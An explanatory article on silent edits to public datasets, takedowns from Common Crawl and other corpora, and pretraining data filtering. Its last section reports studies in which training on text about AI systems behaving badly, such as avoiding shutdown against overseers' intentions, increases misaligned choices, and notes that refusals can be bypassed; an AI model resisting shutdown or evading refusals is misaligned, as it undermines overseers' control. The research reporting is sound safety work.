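# Change logs and provenance for edited public training datasets

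## What it means to alter a dataset silently

A silent alteration is a change to a published dataset, or to a copy that someone passes on, that nobody announces or records where users would find it. A public dataset is one that its publisher lets anyone use, such as a set of survey tables, photographs or text copied from the web. Researchers draw statistics from these datasets, and developers use them to train and test AI models. Many change after release. Publishers correct errors, remove items after complaints, mask names and reword labels. Other people edit a dataset and pass the result on under the old name. Some publishers record such changes in a change log, while others keep no log or leave it blank.

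### US federal health datasets in early 2025

*Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), published in the medical journal The Lancet in July 2025, compared 232 US government health datasets with archived copies. Agencies had substantially altered 114 of them (49%), according to a passage from the article posted to a forum for users of federal data (Mather, 2025, *July 3 Article in the Lancet*). In 106 of the 114, the agency had replaced the word "gender" with "sex". Only 15 of the 114 carried any notice of the change.

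*Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Freilich and Kesselheim checked federal datasets for undeclared edits. They searched the agencies' own catalogues for every dataset from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed as modified between January 20 and March 25, 2025. They dropped duplicates and anything that an agency refreshes at least monthly, which left 232 datasets. For each one, they found a copy from before that period, usually in the Internet Archive, and compared the two texts with a word processor's comparison tool. They then checked whether the agency had declared the edit in the change log at the foot of the dataset's page.

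The main example is a VA table of veterans who used health care in 2021. The VA published it in 2022 and did not change it until March 5, 2025, when it renamed the "gender" column "sex" and made the same swap in the title and description. On May 1 the change log was still empty, with the text "No changes have been archived yet" (quoted in Dolan).

The federal data catalogue has an entry for a table that closely matches this one, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *FY 2021 Total Number of Veterans, Veteran VA Users* (2025). Its title now ends "by Sex and Age Group", but its web address still contains "gende", which is "gender" cut short. The catalogue created the entry in December 2022, but the entry lists March 6, 2025 as the date of first publication. A companion table by race, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *FY 2021 Total Number of Veterans, Veteran VA Users* (2022), keeps its original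 date of November 2022. Apparently a person or a program overwrote the older date during the edit. A reader of the entry would take the edited table for the original.

The log may be empty because nobody turned it on for the VA table. The VA's web addresses follow the pattern of Socrata, a software product for open data portals, so the department probably uses it. Socrata's *Introducing Dataset Archiving* explains that the "Dataset Changelog" covers only datasets that staff have enrolled, one by one. Staff with the right permissions can also hide individual versions from the public. If nobody enrolled the VA table, the log would have stayed empty whatever the department did to the data. In that case the VA did not wipe the log, but a user who sees a heading for changes with nothing under it would still reasonably conclude that there were none.

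Freilich and Kesselheim compared words and did not recheck numbers, so they could not establish whether any figures changed along with the labels. The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* adds that many datasets had no archived copy, so the sample may not represent federal data in general. The 49% is a share of datasets with a recent modification date, so it is a poor measure of how much of the government's data changed overall. The study also has no baseline from earlier administrations, and Freilich and Kesselheim judged by hand which edits were substantive.

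The motive is also uncertain, because the agencies had not explained the changes when the study appeared. Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that staff were complying with a presidential directive against "gender ideology". The timing fits that explanation, since 72% of the changes were made in March, compared with 4% in late January.

Some of the edits may have been improvements. The Journalist's Resource reports that in a quarter of the altered datasets, the swap made the description more consistent, because the agency had been using both words for the same data. But people can answer a question about gender differently from one about sex, so a researcher who finds a column headed "sex" needs to know which question the survey asked. If the log is blank, the researcher can't tell a correct edit from a misleading one.

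### Versions, derivatives and provenance

A corpus is a large dataset of text, images or code. People often use the word for the material that trains language models.

A version is a fixed state of a dataset that users can name and tell apart from every other state. The VA table has had at least two versions, but the department gave users no names for them. The network-data repository in *Hypergraphx-data* (2026) versions its datasets properly, giving each one a three-part number that separates major changes from additions and small corrections, its own change log, and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data.

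A derivative is a dataset that someone makes from another by selecting, editing, translating or merging it. The Research Data Alliance, an international body that works on data sharing, reproduces guidance from the web standards organisation W3C that there is "no consensus" on when a changed dataset becomes a different one rather than a new version. *SAVeD* (2025), which presents a tool for finding related tables when no metadata links them, uses "version" broadly. If two developers each prepare the table of Titanic passengers for machine learning in their own way, *SAVeD* counts both results as versions. It is clearer to call those derivatives and to keep "version" for the successive states of a dataset under one publisher, because different people are responsible for explaining the change in each case.

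Provenance is the record of where data came from and every step it went through. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) page gives part of this record. It lists the two sources behind the counts, a population projection and a file of benefit users, but doesn't mention the March 2025 step. A change log is a narrower, dated record of what someone changed between two versions, who did it and why. A modification date shows only when the change happened. The VA's catalogue record was later given a new modification date, August 11, 2026, again without a reason.

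A careful change log can still omit changes in provenance. Overture Maps, a project that publishes open map data, warns users that its change log lists a map feature as unchanged if only its source has changed.

### Kinds of change

Most edits to a dataset fall under one of five headings.

- Deletion: the publisher removes chosen items, columns or a whole dataset. The CDC removed 203 databases between January 21 and February 11, 2025.
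- Redaction: the publisher removes or masks part of an item and keeps the rest. A hospital blacks out the patient's name in a clinical note.
- Filtering: the publisher drops items, or parts of them, by a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). The VA table omits 1,458 users of VA services because their sex is missing from the records.
- Rewriting: the publisher replaces the wording of an item and keeps the item. "Are PTSD clinical trials gender diverse?" became "Do PTSD clinical trials include men and women?"
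- Relabelling: the publisher renames a column, category or class and leaves the values under it alone. "Gender" became "sex".

These changes differ in how easily a user can spot them. Anyone who counts rows will notice a large deletion. Rewriting and relabelling leave the row count unchanged, and a program that reads columns by position will still run without an error. Relabelling a single header, even by one word, changes the meaning of every row beneath it. In the Lancet study, 89 of the 114 altered datasets had relabelled column headers or categories. The other 25 had changes only to tags or descriptive text.

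Agencies often delete part of a dataset and continue the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* reports that hundreds of continuing federal datasets have lost variables, most often gender identity, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity. On October 5, 2026, only 38 of the 375 entries in dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* were whole datasets that an agency had ended.

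### Before release, in place, or in a copy

The same edit raises different problems depending on who makes it and when.

Selecting data before the first release can mislead people, but it is not a silent alteration, because it changes nothing already published. Lurye and Ma's *Trump administration scrubs data on gender-based bullying from school civil rights survey* reports that in September 2026 the US government released an update to a major survey on civil rights in schools without its data on nonbinary students. Users of that release have no earlier file to compare it with. Every dataset involves some selection, and a publisher can explain it in the description, as the VA did when it stated how many people its table omits and why.

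Editing a published dataset in place is the plainest case of silent alteration. The new file replaces the old one under the same name and address, so people who downloaded it in different months hold different data without knowing it. The federal Household Pulse Survey lost its gender identity fields, which were back in its historical data by May 2026. Anyone who downloaded it in between has a version that differs from both the original and the restored one. If nobody saved the earlier file, the change may be impossible to reconstruct. The Federation of American Scientists found that the Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity overnight and that nobody had archived the report, so no before-and-after comparison exists.

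The third situation is an edited copy of someone else's dataset. The original usually stays where it was, but the edited copy has the same name, which causes confusion. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a technique for training classifiers when one class is rare. Of the 1,756 dataset entries it lists, the researchers had changed the data themselves in 347. For another 195, readers cannot tell from the paper how the researchers obtained the data. Most of the changes had legitimate purposes, such as merging several classes into two, or removing rare examples to make the task harder. But researchers rarely shared the modified data, and only 25 of the 44 papers involved state a purpose for the change. Nine papers modify a dataset named "vehicle" and together report seven different combinations of size and rare-class count, so a reader who compares accuracy on "vehicle"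 across those papers is comparing results on different data.

### From web crawl to model

Text corpora for AI are made in several stages, and someone can edit the data at each one. The first stage is usually a web crawl, in which a program follows links and saves a copy of every page it reaches. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, publishes such copies for anyone to use. A dataset maker takes the raw crawl, strips out menus and page code, removes duplicates, drops pages that fail tests of language or quality, and publishes the remainder as a cleaned corpus. Other groups build derivatives by filtering the cleaned corpus further, translating it or merging it with books and code. A model developer then chooses several corpora, decides how much of each to use, and trains a model on the mixture. An edit to one corpus carries into copies made from it later, but does not change its source or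 any copies that already exist. If a publisher deletes a page, later copies will lack it unless someone adds it again from elsewhere, but earlier copies will still contain it, and any model already trained on it will still have been trained on it. The finished model contains no list of its training documents, so a developer who did not record which version of a corpus they used cannot recover that information from the model.

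### When a recorded change is still silent

Judging whether an edit was silent is harder when the publisher has logged something than when the log is empty, and a test from another field is useful here. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied AI developers' safety frameworks, documents in which a company states how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. For each change between two versions, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment, or its general class, but not the direction or substance of the change, the change is partially announced. Otherwise it is silent.

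Where companies had published an account, 30% of 392 material changes were silent and another 34% were only partially announced. The 34% is less certain, because language models did much of the coding and disagreed mostly about where "announced" ends and "partially announced" begins. Zhu also found nine cases in which a company replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label. Zhu uses "silent" to describe what a reader can see and infers no motive from it. This usage also suits datasets, where a log may be blank because nobody switched on a setting.

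A change can be silent even when a notice exists, if the notice is somewhere users do not look. The Federation of American Scientists points out that federal filings on a government paperwork site document the removal of gender from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. A specialist can find these filings, but a student who downloads the survey file probably never will. The notice has to be on the dataset's page, in the download, or in the paper that reports results from an edited copy. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* applies the same standard to research papers. A file name such as "yeast-0-5-6-7-9_vs_4" shows how someone regrouped the classes, but a paper that uses its own choice of classes and prints only "Yeast" leaves readers to assume it used the original dataset.

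The dataindex.us list and others like it do not solve this, because most users never visit an outside monitor's records. A publisher's central log can have the same weakness. The City of Vancouver's *Open data change log* covers the city's whole catalogue but is a separate dataset. It leaves out smaller changes, such as "renaming a field in an existing dataset". It could therefore omit an edit like the VA's, unless staff treated the edit as a change of definition, which the log covers. Vancouver at least states its rule openly and lets users follow a single dataset for updates.

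Even in the right place, a log whose only entry is "minor fixes" is at most a partial announcement in Zhu's terms, because users learn that something changed but cannot tell whether it matters to them. The publisher is also badly placed to decide what is minor. Swapping "gender" for "sex" is a one-word fix to someone who wants the total number of veterans but a serious problem for someone who studies transgender patients.

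A log of every corrected comma could bury the entries people need. The *Version and Changelog* (2022) in California's open data handbook sensibly omits minor fixes "like typos or grammar" and points readers to the complete edit history. Datasets can have the same arrangement when software records the changes. DANS's *Are there log files that track mutations to datasets?* explains that the Dutch archive's system logs every change to a published dataset, sorts changes into minor and major versions, and lets anyone view the differences. Users who can inspect both versions can check whether a change was minor instead of relying on the publisher's opinion.

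## Removing material on request: takedowns and redactions

A takedown is the removal of material, or of a whole dataset, after a complaint, a legal demand or the discovery of harm. The request normally comes from outside, for example from a newspaper, author or programmer who has found their own work in a dataset. Somebody then has to locate the material so that the publisher can remove it. The publisher may leave a notice, and people who already downloaded the dataset may or may not update their copies. A takedown can fail at any of these steps, often without the person who asked finding out.

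Since 2023, news publishers have been in dispute with Common Crawl, the web archive used to build many text corpora. The dispute shows most of the ways a takedown can go wrong.

### Making the request

The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove the articles it had collected. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper said the archive held at least 16 million records from its websites, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, followed with letters beginning in July 2024. The French magazine publishers' union, SEPM, and a second French press group wanted their members' content removed from Common Crawl and from C4 and Oscar, two corpora that other groups had built from it (SEPM, 2025). The News/Media Alliance, the main US news trade body, attached hundreds of domain names to its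 *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026). The group behind the letter comprised 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

These letters combine two easily confused demands, an opt-out from future crawls and the removal of pages already copied. Site owners can also opt out without writing to anyone by blocking the crawler in robots.txt, a file that well-behaved crawlers check before they copy a site. Neither way of opting out affects pages from past crawls, which need a separate removal request. If a publisher asks for both and the archive replies that it has "complied", the publisher can't be sure which demand the archive means.

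### Finding the material

A publisher has to know what a dataset contains before it can check a removal. In 2024, the Dutch anti-piracy foundation BREIN had a Dutch-language training dataset taken offline. The dataset held tens of thousands of books, as well as news text and film subtitles. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch foundation takes down dataset illegally used for training AI* (2024) recounts that BREIN searched it for the wording of a standard copyright notice. This simple method would miss any text without the notice, such as a book whose front matter had been trimmed off.

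A publisher can search Common Crawl by web address to find pages from its own domain, but that search won't find articles reprinted on other sites. The publisher also has no reliable total to check the results against. Each crawl is a sample of the web, and Common Crawl staff warned on its *Blog* in 2026 that measuring how many pages they hold from one website is "a lot more complicated than you might think".

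### What Common Crawl removed

Common Crawl stores its pages in WARC files, a standard format for web archives. Each file is a sequence of records, and a typical record contains one page as the website's server sent it. Common Crawl also publishes the pages' plain text and metadata in separate files.

The index is separate from the WARC files that hold the pages. According to Common Crawl, each index entry gives a page's address, the time of capture, the name of the WARC file, the record's position and length in that file, and a checksum of the content. To read one page, a program looks up the address, gets the file name and position, and downloads only those bytes. Deleting the index entry removes this location information but leaves the page in the WARC file.

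For his November 4, 2025 article *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work*, Atlantic journalist Alex Reisner checked Common Crawl's files as well as its search tool. According to PPC Land's summary, a search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 through 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contain Times articles. Searches for more than 1,000 other domains returned the same false result for several crawls. Most of these domains belonged to publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and The Washington Post, whose owners had sent Common Crawl legal requests.

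Reisner also checked the modification times that the storage system logs for every file, and no content file appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl has released new files every few weeks since then, so this presumably means that nobody had altered a file after its release. Overwriting a file gives it a new modification time, so the finding is good evidence that the foundation had not cut articles out of existing files. Deleting a whole file would leave no new modification time, but Reisner found large quantities of the disputed articles still in place.

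Meanwhile, the foundation had been telling publishers that removal was under way. Its attorney wrote to the Danish Rights Alliance in December 2024 that about 50% of the members' content had been removed. It told other publishers that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. Rich Skrenta, the foundation's executive director, did not answer when Reisner asked where these figures came from. They may be the percentage of index entries that had been hidden, in which case they could be correct even though no articles had been deleted from the files.

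Skrenta (2025) replied in *Setting the Record Straight* on the day the article appeared and denied lying to publishers. He wrote that WARC files are immutable and that the foundation cannot edit them after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools and indices. Skrenta thus concedes Reisner's main factual point, that the old articles are still in the archive.

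The technical argument is partly right. If someone cuts a record out of a WARC file, every later record shifts, and the index entries for the rest of that file point to the wrong bytes. The file's hash also changes, so anyone who checks a download against the old hash gets a mismatch. Although it would be slow and expensive across petabytes of data, the foundation could publish a corrected file and index and explain the difference.

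Common Crawl's archive already has gaps. Its *Errata* lists a WARC file missing from the June 2017 crawl, though the file's index entries remain and the rest of the crawl is still usable. The News/Media Alliance points out that the foundation's terms of use allow it to remove any crawled content at any time. Cost therefore seems a better explanation than impossibility for any failure to remove material.

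Because of this history, the word "removed" is hard to interpret in other cases. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports that Common Crawl removed 2 million Dutch news articles on request. A reader can't tell from that whether Common Crawl deleted the articles from its files or only from its index.

### Why hiding the index entry misleads people

Skrenta defends the "no captures" result by saying that the search tools exist for efficient search and were never meant to confirm legal removals. He writes that the result reflects how the foundation generates its indices, "not what is stored internally". But he also writes that the foundation makes addresses inaccessible when publishers ask, so the gap for these domains is deliberate, and the tool doesn't indicate this. His defence would be fair if the gaps were accidental.

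The person who asked for the removal is likely to think it has happened, which leaves them no reason to keep asking. At least one publisher told Reisner that it had used the search tool and concluded that its content was gone.

The index can also mislead researchers in the opposite direction. "No captures" might mean that the crawler never reached the site, that the owner blocked it, or that the foundation hid pages it still has. Someone who used the index to measure how much of a 2019 crawl came from newspapers would count no pages from The New York Times. But developers who build a corpus from the same crawl usually read the files straight through without consulting the index, so they collect the Times articles too. Google built C4 this way, from the plain-text files of the April 2019 crawl. A description of training data that relies on the index will therefore understate news content,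 especially from the publishers who objected.

Hiding entries doesn't stop determined people from finding the pages. Common Crawl's *Index Server* offers the data and index files as free downloads and invites people to run their own index servers. Anyone who saved an older index can still look up a hidden page, and could list what the foundation hid by comparing the old index with the current one. Hiding entries is most likely to mislead people who depend on the public search page, including most publishers.

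### Copies that people have already downloaded

Deleting material from Common Crawl would not remove it from the corpora already built from that source. According to PPC Land, more than 50 such corpora exist, including C4, FineWeb and DCLM, with tens of millions of downloads between them. The Danish Rights Alliance counted almost 200,000 downloads of C4 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, in July and August of a single year.

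The foundation itself has several places to check. It hosts some training datasets derived from its crawls, including one for Nvidia. Its main storage is at Amazon, and in 2026 it began putting crawls on Hugging Face as well. Anyone can download the data without registering, so the foundation has no list of users to notify.

Stefan Baack, then a researcher at Mozilla, suggested in 2024 that Common Crawl should require users to credit it. Publishers could then trace where their work had gone. Skrenta told Reisner that he had no plans to do this: "We can't police that whole thing". In a submission to the UK government, Common Crawl argued that model developers, rather than archives, should have to apply the opt-outs. This division of labour is reasonable only if developers know which owners have opted out.

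Taking a whole dataset offline has the same limitation. *Dutch copyright group shuts down AI training dataset* (dig.watch) reports that the person who offered the Dutch dataset complied with BREIN's demand, but that BREIN's director said it was hard to establish whether AI companies had already used the data.

### What notice Common Crawl left

For years, Common Crawl's users could see which sites had blocked its crawler but not which had sent a legal letter. In *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*, Nayak (2025) asked on the archive's mailing list which websites it does not crawl and since when. Greg Lindahl replied for Common Crawl that users don't directly see the publishers who send legal letters. Another list member added that the archive has saved every crawl's robots.txt files since 2016, so a site that blocks the crawler leaves a dated public record.

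In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing an opt-out registry, a list of every legal request it had received, explaining that many users did not know about these requests. By June 2026, the registry included the BBC, The Guardian, Le Monde, Reuters and The Washington Post, and one entry from the News/Media Alliance covered more than 900 websites.

The registry was an improvement, since developers who want to respect the requests can now exclude the listed sites. But it doesn't record what the foundation did about each request. Researchers also need to know which crawls still contain a site's pages and whether the foundation has hidden their index entries. The News/Media Alliance objects that the registry is one of 27 links at the bottom of the home page, and that the foundation doesn't tell users there to avoid the listed content.

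The foundation also has a log of known problems, which Common Crawl (2024) introduced as a "central reference" for errors and corrections. In November 2026, the log had 21 entries, and none mentioned a legal removal or a hidden index entry. One entry describes a faulty exclusion list that kept some country-level domains out of the crawls from September 2022 to October 2023. Users can therefore learn from the log about sites that the foundation excluded by mistake, but not about those it excluded on purpose. This fits poorly with Skrenta's statement that "every update is logged and timestamped".

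The registry did not end the dispute. The News/Media Alliance wrote in April 2026 that some of its members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier, without success. In June, Digital Content Next, another US publishers' association, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. According to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026), the association demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already held. It also alleged that the foundation had sometimes confirmed compliance, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented the removals. The association's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

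No public resolution had followed by late November 2026. Since Skrenta's reply, the foundation has not announced a removal in the title of any blog post. Common Crawl added another 2.2 billion pages in its November crawl (*November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), and its website menu still links to the registry, now called the "Opt-Out Ledger".

### The Stack: new versions and a duty to update

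The Stack is a large corpus of source code that BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, first published in 2022. Programmers can enter their user name for GitHub, the site where most of the code came from, to see which of their projects are in the dataset. To opt out, they file a public request on GitHub.

BigCode then leaves the code out of the next version. Version 1.1 excludes code covered by requests up to November 15, 2022, and version 1.2 extends the cutoff to February 9, 2023. The dataset's page gives both dates.

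Unlike Common Crawl, BigCode also tries to get existing copies updated. Before people can download The Stack, they must accept terms of use that require them to replace their copy with the most recent version the maintainers designate as usable, and to impose the same terms if they pass the dataset on. BigCode says it will email users when the designated version changes, but it has no obvious way to check that they update.

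A later user can learn that BigCode removed code on request, up to what date, and who asked. Working out exactly which files are missing is harder. Version 1.1 also changed the list of accepted licences and went from 30 programming languages to 358, so comparing the sizes of the two versions doesn't show how much code was removed through opt-outs. The update rule also makes research harder to reproduce, because someone who trained a model on version 1.0 has agreed to give up the data they would need to repeat the experiment.

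BigCode also redacted code when it prepared data from The Stack to train StarCoder, a code-writing model released in 2023. It used a detection program to find personal details, then masked them. It replaced names, email addresses, passwords and access keys with labelled placeholders, so readers can tell what kind of information was removed. But it replaced IP addresses with realistic invented ones, which a reader who has not seen the documentation would take for the original code.

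### The Enron emails: deletions without a count

In 2003, a US energy regulator published the internal email of Enron, which had collapsed in an accounting scandal. Carnegie Mellon University distributes the best-known research version, about half a million messages from roughly 150 people, most of them senior managers. According to the university's page, "some messages" were deleted entirely in a "redaction effort" after requests from affected employees.

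The university has since replaced its version several times. The current one dates from May 2015. The page asks anyone with the 2004, 2009 or 2011 version to switch to it or change their own copy to match, but no terms of use require this.

A later user can learn from the page that messages are missing and roughly why, but not how many were removed at the employees' request or from whose mailboxes. So someone studying who wrote to whom at Enron can't judge whether the gaps affect their results. Deletion may also protect the employees less than they hoped, because a deleted email can survive in another person's mailbox or as quoted text in a reply.

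Several other copies of the Enron email corpus are in use, and their makers cleaned them in different ways. Klimt and Yang, who introduced the corpus to research on email sorting in 2004, started with 619,446 messages and kept 200,399. Shetty and Adibi published a database with 252,759 messages. In 2013, the software company Nuix released a copy from which it had removed more than 10,000 items with private information such as credit card numbers. "The Enron emails" can mean any of these, and a message that one distributor deleted at an employee's request may still be in another's copy.

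### Books3: a whole component withdrawn

Books3 was a collection of about 197,000 plain-text books that the developer Shawn Presser assembled in 2020 from a pirate library. The research group EleutherAI included it in The Pile, a corpus in which it made up about 12% of the training mixture. After the Danish Rights Alliance complained in 2023, the site that hosted the file took it down. Hugging Face also disabled its copy but kept the page, with a notice that the dataset is defunct because of reported copyright infringement. LAION withdrew an entire image dataset, LAION-5B, after researchers found links to child abuse images in it.

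When a publisher withdraws an entire named component, the loss is fairly easy to describe. EleutherAI's paper on The Pile still gives the size and origin of Books3, so later users can tell what share of the corpus is gone and why. Reisner, who worked outside EleutherAI, compiled the list of books by extracting identifying numbers from the text. In September 2023 he published a searchable database of about 183,000 titles, which let authors check whether their work was in it.

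The name "The Pile" is now ambiguous. Earlier copies, which include Books3, still circulate, and other people have produced versions without it. One of these is named "pile-uncopyrighted", so users can at least tell that it differs from the original.

### A fixed archive and a right to removal

People who keep archives have good reasons to resist edits. Freilich and Kesselheim could detect the changes to US federal health data only because someone had saved the earlier pages. If owners could delete anything from web archives, an agency or company that quietly rewrote a page could have the original deleted too. Researchers also need the same data to repeat one another's work, and Common Crawl counts more than 10,000 papers that cite its datasets.

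Removal and blocking also change what is left. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) argues that owners' defences against AI companies are already making less information openly available, and that the most valuable content is the most likely to disappear. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories, according to a Nieman Lab count in Techdirt's *internet archive* coverage. Many publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive, but these limits also reduce historians' access.

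Publishers object that they did not agree to the copying. Digital Content Next argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so owners should not have to find each copy and object to it. Many publishers also want to sell licences to AI companies, which is harder when the same articles are free in an archive. They can also argue that going to the archive first is more practical, because it is one organisation with a known address, while dozens of corpora are derived from it and anyone can make another.

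Private individuals have an even stronger claim to removal. Most of the people in the Enron emails had nothing to do with the fraud and were writing to colleagues, with no thought of publication. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances.

An archive that receives a copyright complaint could give both publishers and researchers much of what they want. Reproducible research requires that others can tell when a version has changed, but not that every article stay on free public download. The archive could publish a new version without the disputed pages, record the removal, and keep the original where researchers can apply to consult it. Someone would have to pay for this, and fewer people could repeat experiments on the withdrawn pages. Publishers who object to any unlicensed copy would still object to the stored original.

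A sealed copy would not help a former Enron employee who wants a private message destroyed. If the archive grants that request, it can keep no copy of the text, and later researchers will have only a record that the message existed.

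## Filtering and rewriting corpora to change what models learn

Takedowns usually start with a complaint, but developers also remove material that nobody has complained about, because they don't want a model to learn from it. They may want to limit what a model learns about biological weapons, or to train it on less text about AI systems deceiving people. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite documents into cleaner training text.

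Most of these edits affect pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. In the later stages, called post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Users can often get around a refusal with a carefully worded prompt, or remove it with a little more training. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning dangerous information in the first place, so that it has none to reveal even when it fails to refuse.

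### How to filter a corpus by topic

The developer first writes down what counts as unwanted content. This is difficult for a topic like virology, where the same facts help vaccine researchers and weapon makers. The developer then needs a way to recognise that content. The simplest is a blocklist of words. More precise options are to train a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless documents, or to give a large language model the written definition and ask it to classify each document.

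A classifier scores every document, and the developer drops those that score above a chosen threshold. To measure the effect, the developer trains one model on the filtered corpus and another on the unfiltered one, then tests both on the unwanted topic and on harmless subjects.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 are about the unwanted topic. These invented figures show what might happen at three thresholds:

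| Threshold | Unwanted documents removed | Unwanted documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 9,000 |
| 0.2 | 990 | 10 | 90,000 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly removes fewer than 1% of the harmless documents, but harmless documents are so common that they make up 10 of every 11 removed. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 removes another 90 unwanted documents and another 81,000 harmless ones. The harmless documents removed are unlikely to be a random sample, since a filter for biological weapons will mostly remove ordinary biology and medicine.

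A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. The F1 score combines the two and has a maximum of 1.

### Filtering out weapons knowledge

In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's models, write harmful and harmless examples.

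On these examples, the best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted with a written definition of the harmful content. It had an F1 score of 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. A classifier's test score is weak evidence of how well it will filter a real corpus, however. When Chen and colleagues filtered with the small model first and used Sonnet as a second check, models trained on the result did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic examples.

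Filtering with the small model alone worked better. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the tested model's advantage over chance. The drop is still only 2.9 percentage points, and the tested model knew little about the subject even without filtering.

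EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, had a larger effect. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens. Their first filter was a blocklist of about 6,000 terms found mainly in papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 90% of the total, stayed in. The researchers either dropped the rest or sent them to a classifier that could restore harmless ones. Screening more than 400 million documents added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

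The best filters brought the models close to chance on about 1,200 questions covering background knowledge for biological weapons, with no notable loss on general tests. The researchers then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, as someone who had downloaded the model might do. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. When the researchers put the relevant abstract in the prompt, however, the filtered models scored close to the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore offers little protection if a model can search the web for the missing information.

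EleutherAI concluded that removing too little data is a more common problem than removing too much, because the models still performed well with a tenth of their data removed. That is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but four broad benchmarks can't show whether the corpus is still useful for studying, say, public health writing.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Dropping a whole document because of one bad paragraph wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A classifier labelled each token by its context, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

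They then tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. The first keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but never trains the model to predict them. The second doesn't train the model to predict them either, and it replaces each one with a placeholder in the input.

Rathi and Radford compared the methods at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. Token filtering with placeholders left their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, though even the largest model was small by current standards.

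Token filtering is also harder to detect. The number of documents stays the same, and if training skips the medical tokens, the corpus files don't need to change. A researcher could download the exact files the developer used and still not know which tokens the model learned from.

### Changing how a corpus describes AI

Developers can also edit a corpus to change how a model behaves. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about AI, such as science fiction and research on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes models behave worse. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a public web corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

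The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered data. For another, they removed most discussion of AI using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the main corpus. They trained two more models on the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents showing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against the intentions of the people in charge, for example by avoiding a shutdown. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the scenarios in the questions based on articles, but not for those based on textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

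| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues prefer adding documents over filtering, partly because the effect was larger. Adding is also more practical because a developer doesn't have to find every unwanted passage in an existing mixture. They suggest that the added documents work better because many of them show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered data rarely shows AI in such situations. They would still filter some material, such as detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning. Adding the new documents to filtered data worked about as well as adding them to unfiltered data.

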